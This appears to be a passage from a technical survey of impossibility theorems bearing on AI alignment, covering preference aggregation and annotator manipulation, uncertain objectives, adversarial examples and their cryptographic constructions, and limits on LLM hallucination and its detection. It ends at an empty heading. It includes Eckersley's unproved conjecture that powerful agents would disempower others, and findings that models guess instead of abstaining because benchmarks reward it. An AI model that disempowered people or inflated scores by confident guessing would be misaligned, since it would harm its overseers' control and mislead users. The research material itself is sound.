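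This first theorem permits every combination of rankings, but a real model may be unable to produce some of them. Qiu's stronger theorem identifies which restrictions matter. An ordering "a above b" is privileged if every permitted policy that ranks b above a remains permitted when we swap the two. The impossibility holds if some issue has a loop of privileged orderings, such as a above b, b above c and c above a. Without such a loop, in a sense that the theorem makes precise, the conditions are compatible. Qiu suggests that the built-in tendencies of neural networks create privileged orderings, but the theorem does not show whether any trained model has a loop.

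### Annotators who misreport

So far, the annotators have been honest. Suppose that one of the three annotators who favour A in the earlier example falsely ranks the responses A, C, B. A and B then tie with 6 points each. If one of the other two also claims to prefer C to B, A wins.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that voting rules with three or more possible winners generally allow such manipulation. Allan Gibbard's more general 1973 theorem covers any procedure in which people's actions, such as casting ballots, clicking on preferred answers or demonstrating a task, determine one outcome. Suppose at least three outcomes are possible, people may have any preferences, and nobody is a dictator. Then at least one person could have preferences that leave them with no action that is best regardless of what others do.

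Fickinger and colleagues considered such impossibility results in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), which extends the framework behind the off-switch game to a robot that serves several people. In one version, people first show their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs. Someone might choose an option they like less to mislead the robot, but they get a lower payoff from that choice, which reduces the incentive to mislead.

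Recent training methods avoid Gibbard's conclusion by changing his assumptions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model will face a known distribution of two-answer questions, and that a person's welfare is the sum of the effects of all the answers. People can then vote on each question separately. A false vote can only make the answer to that question worse for the voter, so nobody gains by lying.

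Voting on each question separately would fail if the value of one answer depended on another, for instance because people want consistent advice. It also ignores how strongly people feel. Adding up scores takes that strength into account and avoids Arrow's conclusion, but it gives people a reason to exaggerate that voting on each question doesn't.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and adopts their preferred behaviour. No one gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are picked. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as this lottery, exactly or as closely as desired, so developers don't need to draw lots.

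Both mechanisms start from complete reported preferences, whereas RLHF has to estimate preferences from noisy comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues address this by estimating each annotator's preferences separately and taking a median, which makes their method approximately strategy-proof. An example with a single number shows why a median helps. If three people want caution levels of 2, 5 and 6, their average is about 4.3, and the third person can raise it to 6 by claiming to want 11, but the median stays at 5.

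Citing one of these theorems does not show that it applies to an AI safety problem. In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that no model can satisfy every cultural group's morality. They imagine that each group accepts only one action and no two groups accept the same one, and claim that by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem a welfare-maximising model will choose uniformly among these actions. That theorem is about misreporting preferences and does not imply a uniform choice. If every group counts equally, always choosing one group's action satisfies as many groups on average as choosing at random. No policy can satisfy all these groups, but that follows directly from the assumption that they accept no action in common. Two real groups may disagree about one answer and still both accept another.

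### Objectives that remain uncertain

A single person may also hold conflicting principles. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley considers this a harder problem than Arrow's, which he thinks may not apply to AI systems. His source theorems come from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. AI systems that allocate medical care, for example, may have to make such comparisons.

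One theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius uses four conditions:

- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: for any group at a high welfare level and any two lower levels, there is some larger group at the lowest level such that putting everyone at the middle level would be at least as good.
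- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

Suppose a population with everyone at welfare 100 meets the quality condition. Raising everyone to 101 and adding people at welfare 1 makes things no worse. If enough people are added, putting everyone at 2 is at least as good as that, and putting everyone at 3 is strictly better. So the population at 3 is better than the original. But if 3 counts as very low welfare, the quality condition implies that the original is at least as good as the population at 3, which is a contradiction.

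Eckersley's transfer is an instantiation, because the theorem directly covers objective functions that rank all outcomes. It also applies to a function learned from human feedback, if that function ranks every outcome. The system will violate at least one of the four conditions, perhaps without anyone having chosen which.

Eckersley proposes giving up the complete ranking and letting the system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable, much as Thornley's agents have preferential gaps. He proves that at least two comparisons in the cycle must then be uncertain. If only one were uncertain, the others would determine it by transitivity.

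Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking breaks at least one comparison in the cycle, so the comparisons' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1. In a cycle of four comparisons, at least one therefore has a 25% or greater chance of being broken.

The system still needs a rule for choosing actions. If it maximises the probability-weighted average of the possible objectives, it has a complete ranking again, and Arrhenius's theorem applies. Eckersley suggests other rules, such as choosing at random among actions that are likely enough to be best, or asking people when no action is clearly best. These rules avoid committing the system to one ranking, but they will sometimes violate one of the theorem's conditions.

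Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture. The second would need a further argument, because resources and freedom from interference may be useful under nearly all the objectives an agent considers possible.

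## Limits on robustness to small input changes

An attacker might make a model misbehave by slightly altering its input, even if everyone agreed on how the model should behave. Researchers have used two kinds of impossibility theorem to explain why image classifiers are vulnerable to such changes. One comes from high-dimensional geometry and implies that, for some kinds of data, a classifier that makes some errors misclassifies some point close to almost every input. The other comes from cryptography and shows that a robust classifier can exist even though no efficient method can learn it.

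### Errors close to almost every input

On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the edge of a polar cap covering 1% of the surface is about 1.37 from the equator, measured along the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 500 dimensions, the edge of a 1% cap is only about 0.10 from the equator, and most of the surface is also close to the equator.

An isoperimetric inequality from the 1970s makes this precise. Suppose points follow a standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions. Let E be a region with probability μ(E), and let E_ε contain every point within a distance ε of E. Then

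μ(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + ε),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The two sides are equal when E is everything on one side of a flat boundary. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so for large n nearly the same inequality holds with ε√n in place of ε.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) took E to be the set of points that a classifier gets wrong. This transfer is an instantiation, because the inequality already holds for every region. Suppose n is 500 and the error rate is 1%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and √n is 22.4, so at least half of all points lie within about 0.104 of an error, and 99% lie within 0.208. By comparison, two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.41 apart. To double the 0.104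 distance, developers would have to cut the error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained networks to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points. When they searched for errors on the inner sphere, they still found some, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

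The theorem implies that errors will be nearby if a classifier makes enough of them, but it doesn't imply that a classifier must make any. A program that measures a point's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15 makes no errors on this task. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, point out that such a classifier is easy to construct and robust. One of Gilmer and colleagues' simpler networks also learned to separate the spheres perfectly, given unlimited training data.

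### Other spaces and other distributions

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any "concentrated" space, in which every region with at least half the probability is close to almost all points. Suppose that at least half of the points were far from every error. By concentration, almost all points would be close to that half, including some of the errors, which is a contradiction. So more than half of the points are close to an error. By concentration again, almost all points are close to these points, and so are not much further from an error.

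Suppose each input consists of 10,000 independent bits and a classifier has a 1% error rate. An inequality from the mathematician Michel Talagrand implies that, for 99% of inputs, changing at most 304 bits is enough to produce an error. The same calculation applies to training data. If a deterministic training method has a 1% chance of some bad result on 10,000 independent examples, an attacker can raise that chance to 99% by replacing at most 304 of them with other correctly labelled examples.

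For one common family of concentrated spaces, their theorem gives a distance that includes the square root of a sum of two terms, but the proof supports only the sum of their square roots. The correct distance is up to 41% larger, which does not affect the overall conclusion.

These examples assume that the bits, or the training examples, are independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, allow for this with a quantity U, the highest density that a class of images reaches anywhere, relative to a uniform distribution over all possible images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. If a classifier assigns at most half of all possible images to a class, then a random image from that class is either an error already or within Euclidean distance ε of an image with a different label, with a probability of at least

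1 − U e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

With ε = 10, this probability is close to 1 unless U is around 10^274 or more. But a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a class that avoided just the darkest 1% of each number's range would have a U of at least 10^657, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Real image classes are far more restricted than that.

The bound is also weak for the most studied attack, which can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. If that amount is 8/255, a common choice, the formula gives 1 − 5U, which is negative because U is at least 1. Shafahi and colleagues derive a tighter version for classes that take up a small part of the space.

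They also found that having more dimensions does not in itself make images more vulnerable. Turning each pixel of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset into a 2 × 2 block quadruples the number of dimensions. Treated as vectors, the image and the smallest change that can fool every classifier both double in length, so the ratio between them stays the same. In their experiments, classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were much more vulnerable than classifiers for enlarged digits with almost the same number of dimensions. They attribute the difference largely to the greater complexity of photographs, and call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed".

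### Measuring concentration in real images

Whether the geometric argument explains the vulnerability of image classifiers depends on how concentrated real images are. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to estimate this concentration from a sample. The method searches for a region that contains at least a chosen share of the images, such as 5%, and has as few other images as possible within ε of it. If adding everything within ε expands a region from 5% of images to only 18%, then concentration alone cannot force a classifier with a 5% error rate to fail on more than about 18% of images under attack.

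Their search grouped the densest clusters of images into boxes and treated everything outside them as the error region. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) instead used regions on one side of a flat boundary. They first tried both methods on artificial normal data in 784 dimensions, where the correct answer is known from theory. For an error region containing 5% of the data and ε = 1, the correct figure is 25.95%. The new method gave 26.37%, and the old one gave 89.75%.

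The table shows how much the best region grew on held-out images with each method.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 1.15% to 7.24% | 1.25% to 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.3 | 6.13% to 17.46% | 5.24% to 8.01% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 8/255 | 5.94% to 18.13% | 5.22% to 6.28% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 8.83% to 10.17% | 5.23% to 5.56% |

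A leading robust classifier from 2018 misclassified 12.70% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 52.96% under attack, an increase of about 40 percentage points. Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for a region of similar size and found one that grew from 14.22% to 29.21%. Prescott and colleagues' smaller region grew by only about one point. Developers have since trained more robust classifiers, so the gap is now smaller, but the comparison shows that concentration was not the main obstacle in 2018.

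The MNIST results show how a loose measurement can mislead. The 2018 classifier failed on 10.70% of images under attack, and the box method put the limit for a similar error rate at 8.28%. So the classifier seemed nearly as robust as possible, until the flat-boundary method found a region that grew to only 1.75%.

The theorem need not hold for images, because they vary far more in some directions than in others. On a sphere all directions are alike, so an error region is close to most points wherever it lies. MNIST images vary mostly along a few directions, and an error region beyond a flat boundary far out along one of these is far from most images. Gilmer and colleagues found such a region that contained 1% of the images and was 6.59 away from an image on average. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away on average.

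These measurements don't show that anyone can train a classifier whose errors fall in such a region. Prescott and colleagues build their classifier by changing the true labels inside the region to wrong ones, which requires already knowing them. Real classifiers are also more likely to err on ambiguous images than on every image past a flat boundary. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore adds a condition on how uncertain the labels in the error region must be. All four datasets contain only images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller, so larger images might behave differently.

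Theory also supports the idea that structure in the data can help robustness. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives examples on a sphere in 100 dimensions. A fairly robust classifier exists when each class occupies only a small part of the sphere, even though the sphere as a whole exhibits concentration of measure.

### Robust classifiers that no efficient learner can find

A robust classifier might exist but be too hard to learn. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved in 2018 that this can be true for learners restricted to statistical queries. Learners that use individual examples might do better, as they do with parity functions.

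Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removed the restriction by adding a cryptographic assumption. In its task, one class consists of truly random strings and the other of outputs from the Blum-Blum-Shub generator. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of the generator's modulus can tell the classes apart, but without them the outputs look random. An extra bit reveals the class, so ordinary learning is easy until an attacker changes that bit. The result depends on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which fails if factoring is easy.

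Bubeck, Lee and colleagues state that the task has an efficient classifier that tolerates very large changes. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan found in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) that this classifier tolerates only a constant number of changed bits. The prime factors help it recognise an exact output of the generator, so it must try every way of undoing the attacker's changes. If ten bits out of 1,000 are changed, it has about 2.6 × 10^23 combinations to try.

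Degwekar and colleagues fix this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after a limited number of changes. Their task works as follows:

1. Choose a secret key k for a pseudorandom function F, which turns any string x into a bit F_k(x) that nobody can efficiently predict without the key.
2. To make an example, pick a random string x and a class, 0 or 1. Append F_k(x) to x if the class is 0, and the opposite bit if the class is 1.
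3. Encode the result with the error-correcting code.
4. Write the class as an extra bit at the front.

Without an attacker, a classifier only has to read the front bit. The attacker sets that bit to 0 in every example. A classifier that knows k can ignore the front bit, decode the rest and check whether the last bit of the decoded message equals F_k(x). This method is efficient and works even if the attacker changes an eighth of the bits.

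Suppose some efficient learner, which does not know k, did noticeably better than guessing against this attacker. Then someone who had seen values of F_k on random strings could predict its value on a new string x. They would use the known values to make training examples by steps 2 to 4, and train a classifier with the learner. They would then append a random bit r to x, encode the result, put a 0 at the front and run the classifier. If it output class 0, they would predict that F_k(x) is r, and otherwise that it is 1 − r. The prediction is right whenever the classifier is, so it would also be noticeably better than guessing, which contradicts the assumption that F is unpredictable.

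This reduction goes in the right direction because it turns predicting F into a robust learning problem. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is a much weaker assumption than that factoring is hard. Kearns and Valiant had shown in a similar way that ordinary learning can be hard, but here the front bit makes only robust learning hard.

A variant replaces F_k with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute better than by guessing. A robust classifier still exists as a mathematical function, but none can run in a reasonable time.

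The front bit represents any feature that predicts the class well but is easy to alter. Image classifiers may rely on such features, but nothing suggests that the remaining features of a photograph encode its class using a pseudorandom function. The theorem is a worst-case result over learning tasks.

### Hardness that stops the attacker

Computational hardness can also help the defender, because even when an error exists near an input, an attacker still has to find it. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, built a task in which finding such an error is as hard as forging a digital signature.

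The construction starts with any task that has an accurate but vulnerable classifier and attaches a short signature to each input. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer. An attacker who alters the input must also produce a valid signature for the altered version, which no efficient attacker can do. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find a valid signature by trying every possibility, so errors still exist close to many inputs.

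This simple version needs a secret signing key and a public key for checking signatures, and the learner must receive the public key separately from the examples. Garg and colleagues instead generate a new pair of keys for each input and attach the public key to it. An attacker could then substitute their own key, so an error-correcting code spreads the public key over so many bits that replacing it would exceed the number of changes allowed. They also give a task for classifiers that must always answer, such as those that read traffic signs, on which efficient attackers almost never succeed but attackers with unlimited computing power reduce the classifier to guessing.

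The construction relies on signed inputs, so it does not carry over directly to photographs, such as those from a car's camera, because the light reaching the camera is unsigned. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect image classifiers. They also prove that a classifier can resist efficient attackers better than computationally unlimited ones only if some problems in NP are hard on average, which has not been proved.

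For some data, computational hardness does not protect a classifier from attack. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that when the parts of an input are independent, a polynomial-time attacker can find the nearby errors that the geometric argument implies, even if the classifier's original error rate is quite small.

### The choice of distance

All these theorems limit the attacker to changes below some size, so they need a definition of size. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier without anyone noticing might shift or rotate an image slightly, which changes many pixels by a large amount. No standard measure of distance captures exactly the changes that people overlook.

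Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) prove in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* that robustness can require a much larger model when the measure of distance between inputs isn't known in advance. In a simplified example, each input contains three encryptions of its class under three different keys, which are so long that a small model can store only one. Under the measure of distance, the attacker can replace one of the encryptions but not the other two.

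If the developers know which encryption is unprotected, they can store the key to one of the others, which the attacker can't replace. But if the attacker chooses the measure after training, they can choose one that leaves the encryption the model reads unprotected, then replace it with an encryption of the wrong class. A model that stored all three keys could decrypt all three encryptions and take the majority class. In the general version, there are n encryptions, and a model of size ℓ is enough when the measure is known in advance. No efficient classifier with a model smaller than about nℓ/2 is robust to a measure chosen after training.

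Papers also differ on what counts as a successful attack. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) distinguishes two definitions in the literature. Under the first, an attack succeeds if a small change to the input alters the classifier's answer. Under the second, it succeeds if the classifier's answer at the altered input is wrong. The definitions agree if small changes never alter the true label. If a small change does alter the true label, a classifier that correctly changes its answer has been successfully attacked only under the first definition.

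### Why image classifiers remain vulnerable

People mislabel some images, but changes too small to notice do not seem to make them mistake one object for another. This suggests that geometry does not make every imperfect classifier fragile. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn treat human robustness as evidence that robust image classifiers exist. They use it against an earlier theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, which assumes that images come from a smooth function of random normal inputs. Under that theorem, no classifier can withstand changes to an image much larger than the largest change that a small step in those inputs can produce. Human robustness suggests that this largest change is big for real images, so the limit is weak.

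The comparison with people is imperfect. Researchers find a network's errors by calculating how its output responds to each pixel, which they cannot do with a person. People are also robust partly by definition, because human judgement usually defines the correct label. Still, the comparison and the measurements on real datasets together make the purely geometric explanation unlikely.

Recent theory has not restored support for that explanation. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the geometry to networks with random weights, so its result does not limit every possible classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

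A shortage of data could also limit robust learning. For some tasks, ordinary learning needs one example, while robust learning needs a number that grows like √d, where d is the number of dimensions. But Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn prove that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. If a robust classifier can be described in k bits, there are at most 2^k candidates, so a number of examples proportional to k is enough. Their method compares all the candidates, which could take exponential time.

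Degwekar and colleagues argue against the remaining possibility, that learning a robust image classifier takes too much computation. Suppose an efficient robust classifier exists for some task but no efficient learner can find one, and let the attacker alter examples from both classes. The altered classes must still be very different, since the robust classifier separates them, but no efficient algorithm can learn to tell them apart. Any such pair yields a one-way function and, under some further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if ordinary image classification supplied new cryptography, so they suggest that efficient robust learning is possible but nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

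This is a reason for optimism, but not a proof. Their definition of hardness requires a single efficient attacker who defeats every efficient learner. Robust learning could be hard in a weaker sense, in which each classifier needs its own attack, without producing any cryptography. Even if a polynomial-time method exists, it could be too expensive for any developer to use.

In a highly concentrated space, slightly reducing a classifier's error rate will not move its errors far from typical inputs. If one-way functions exist, no efficient training method can find a robust classifier for every task that has one. Neither theorem rules out a robust classifier for photographs.

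## False statements by language models and their detection

Even when nobody is attacking them, language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. A hallucination is not necessarily dishonest, because the model may be reporting its best guess. Researchers have used learning theory to prove limits on how rarely models can hallucinate and how well a program can detect hallucinations.

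### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reduce a classification problem to text generation. The classifier has to tell valid statements from errors. Half of its test set consists of valid statements drawn from the same distribution as the training text, which they assume is free of errors. The other half consists of errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do this job if we accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. They prove that

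err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_class is the share of the test set that the classifier gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the probability the training distribution gives them.

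The proof deals separately with the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

- **Accepted errors.** Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test set, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- **Rejected valid statements.** Suppose these make up a share q of the training distribution, and so q/2 of the test set. The model must give rejected statements a total probability of at least q − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid statements, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

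Adding the two parts gives the inequality. The reduction goes in the direction needed to transfer an impossibility result, because a calibrated model that rarely made errors would provide a good classifier. Such a model is therefore impossible if no good classifier is possible.

When the model answers questions, |V| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question, and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones. Suppose every question asks for someone's birthday. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", but the training text always gives the right date. The model puts all its probability on the right date for 80% of the questions and spreads it evenly over all 365 dates for the rest. Each of those dates gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects the right date for 20% of the questions, which makes it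 wrong on 10% of the test set. The model and the training distribution both give accepted statements a probability of 80%, so δ is zero. The error rate must therefore be at least 2 × 0.10 − 2/364, or about 19.5%. The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

### Facts that appear only once

To apply this to real training data, we need to estimate how many questions concern facts the model has never seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing does this by counting the facts that appear only once in the data. Each of these facts would be unseen if its one example were left out, so the share of training examples that contain them, called the singleton rate (sr), estimates the chance that the next question is about an unseen fact.

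Kalai and colleagues assume that the right answers are random and independent, so that knowing some birthdays is no help with others. For any training method that uses N examples, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears only once. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 18% minus the miscalibration. The bound is nearly tight, because they also describe a calibrated method whose error rate in this case would be at most about 20.1%.

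The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples rather than the number of distinct facts. If one birthday appears eight times and two others appear once each, the rate is 2/10, not 2/3.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) gave an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not include questions or "I don't know" responses. Their bound does not explain why models invent references to books and articles, since most publications are mentioned in many places. They suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. They also use an unusual definition of a fact, which *Innovation* (2026) explains as anything that the training distribution can produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia,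 even a true one.

### What saying "I don't know" changes

Suppose the model in the birthday example outputs "I don't know" whenever it hasn't learned the date. It then makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because δ has grown. The classifier now accepts "I don't know" for a fifth of the questions, so the model gives accepted statements a probability of 100%, while the training distribution still gives them 80%. This makes δ 0.2, and the lower bound falls below zero.

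The theorem allows a model to abstain, but a calibrated model cannot abstain much more often than writers do in its training text. How often they abstain depends on what they knew, not on what the model knows. For example, someone who writes an obituary usually knows the date of birth, so obituaries rarely express doubt about a date that the model may not know.

Calibration is a reasonable assumption for a base model, which has only learned to predict text. If such a model gave accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training tends to make δ small. Later training can make δ large again. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They show that a system can avoid hallucinating if it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic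 with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's web summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable.

Only their theorem about multiple-choice questions assumes that the model must answer. If each question has exactly one valid response and at least C choices, then

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt,

where opt is the lowest classification error that any model of the given type can achieve. This bound has no calibration term. For example, suppose a model predicts each word from only the previous two, and has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". It sees only "out of" in both cases, so opt is 1/2, C is 2, and it must be wrong at least half the time.

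Developers can train models to abstain, but most benchmarks discourage it. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column shows the score with one point deducted for each wrong answer.

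| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Both score worse than a model that never answers once the penalty for wrong answers is applied.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t, so a penalty of 3 makes it worthwhile only above 75%. In February 2026 they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they were still answering too often.

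They also tested a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. When the questions did not mention scoring, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. But with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue more broadly in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every computable language model must hallucinate. They use a diagonal argument, similar to Turing's proof about halting, rather than a reduction.

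For any list of models that a program can generate, we can number the models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question i as something different from model i's answer. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. If we instead define the correct answer to question i as something different from the answers of all the models up to number i, every model is wrong infinitely often. For example, model 5 is wrong on question 5 and every later question. The same argument works for a list with only one model.

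In their proof, Xu and colleagues define the correct answers so that they contradict the models. The proof shows that for every model there is some possible set of correct answers that the model gets wrong, but not that the model is wrong about things people ask about, such as birthdays or medicine. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real world. This doesn't follow, because the correct answers to real questions aren't chosen to contradict a model. Kalai and colleagues' bound is more informative because it bounds the error rate for a specified distribution of questions.

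Xu and colleagues also assume in their definition that the model must answer. Each question has only one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output. Yet they concede later in the paper that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their theorem does not apply to models that get information from outside sources, such as databases.

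Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, object that an infinite set of questions can still be very unlikely to come up. If people ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4 and so on, then the questions after the twentieth have a combined probability of less than one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question, enough correct training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired.

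Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises the training data and returns an empty string for any other question. To memorise an answer to every string of ten characters made from 26 letters and a space, it would need more than 200 trillion examples. They acknowledge that the amount of data may be huge, and that no method can avoid this without further assumptions about the questions. They use the program to argue that real models hallucinate because of the data or the training method, not because of the diagonal argument, and do not offer it as a practical remedy.

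### How much an error-free system can answer

A system that always abstains makes no errors but is useless. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) therefore asks how many questions a system can answer if it is never wrong, and derives a limit from pairs of sets that no algorithm can separate.

Suppose a system always responds to the question "Does this program print 1?" with "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and is never wrong. As in Panigrahy and Sharan's argument about verifiers, we can write a program that asks the system this question about the program itself, then prints 0 if the response is "yes" and 1 otherwise. Either definite answer would be false, so the system must say "I don't know", and the program prints 1. The system therefore fails to answer a question that anyone could settle by running the program.

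This limit applies only if the system must always respond. Otherwise, the system could run the program and wait, but it would never respond about programs that run forever without printing anything.

Imamura applies the same idea to mathematics. In any consistent formal theory that Gödel's theorem covers, an error-free system that always responds must abstain on some statements that the theory can prove or refute. This limit does not apply to Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication, because an algorithm can correctly decide every statement in it. Imamura notes that his result uses standard computability theory and does not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

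### Detecting hallucinations from true statements

If a model does not abstain when it should, a separate program might catch its false statements. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that detecting hallucinations from true examples alone is equivalent to identifying a language from examples, a problem E. Mark Gold studied in 1967.

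A "language" here is any set of statements. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the set of all true statements. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. After each one, it guesses which candidate is the set of true statements. It succeeds if its guesses are eventually right and stay right, even if it never confirms this. A hallucination detector receives the same examples and can also check whether the model would produce a given statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement.

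An identification method can be turned into a detection method. The detector runs the learner and checks a growing list of statements for any that the model would produce but the learner's current guess excludes. Once the guess is right, the detector will eventually find a false statement if the model produces any.

The impossibility result needs the other direction, from identification to detection. Suppose we have a detector. To identify the true language, we consider a growing list of candidates and discard any that lacks a true statement we have seen. This test never removes a candidate that contains all the true statements and some false ones. So we run the detector on each remaining candidate, as if a model produced exactly the statements in it. The detector eventually flags every candidate with false statements and clears the right one. We guess the first candidate on the list that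 passes both tests.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify, and Karbasi and colleagues describe these collections as very limited. Detection is impossible, for example, when the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either only the first n are true, for some n, or all of them are. The model produces every statement. We show the detector statement 1 repeatedly until it flags the model, as it must if only statement 1 is true. We then add statement 2, wait for the detector to flag the model again, and continue this way forever. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates. But the detector flags it infinitely often, so it never settles on the right answer.

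Karbasi and colleagues' example of an impossible case is mistaken. Their candidate sets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and a learner can identify the right one by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen.

The theorem requires a detector to work for any set of statements that a model might produce, and a single false statement among infinitely many counts as hallucination. A tool that catches most of the false statements in ordinary answers would therefore not contradict the theorem. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying an easier problem, in which the detector only has to determine whether the density of false statements exceeds some threshold.

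### Why labelled false statements help

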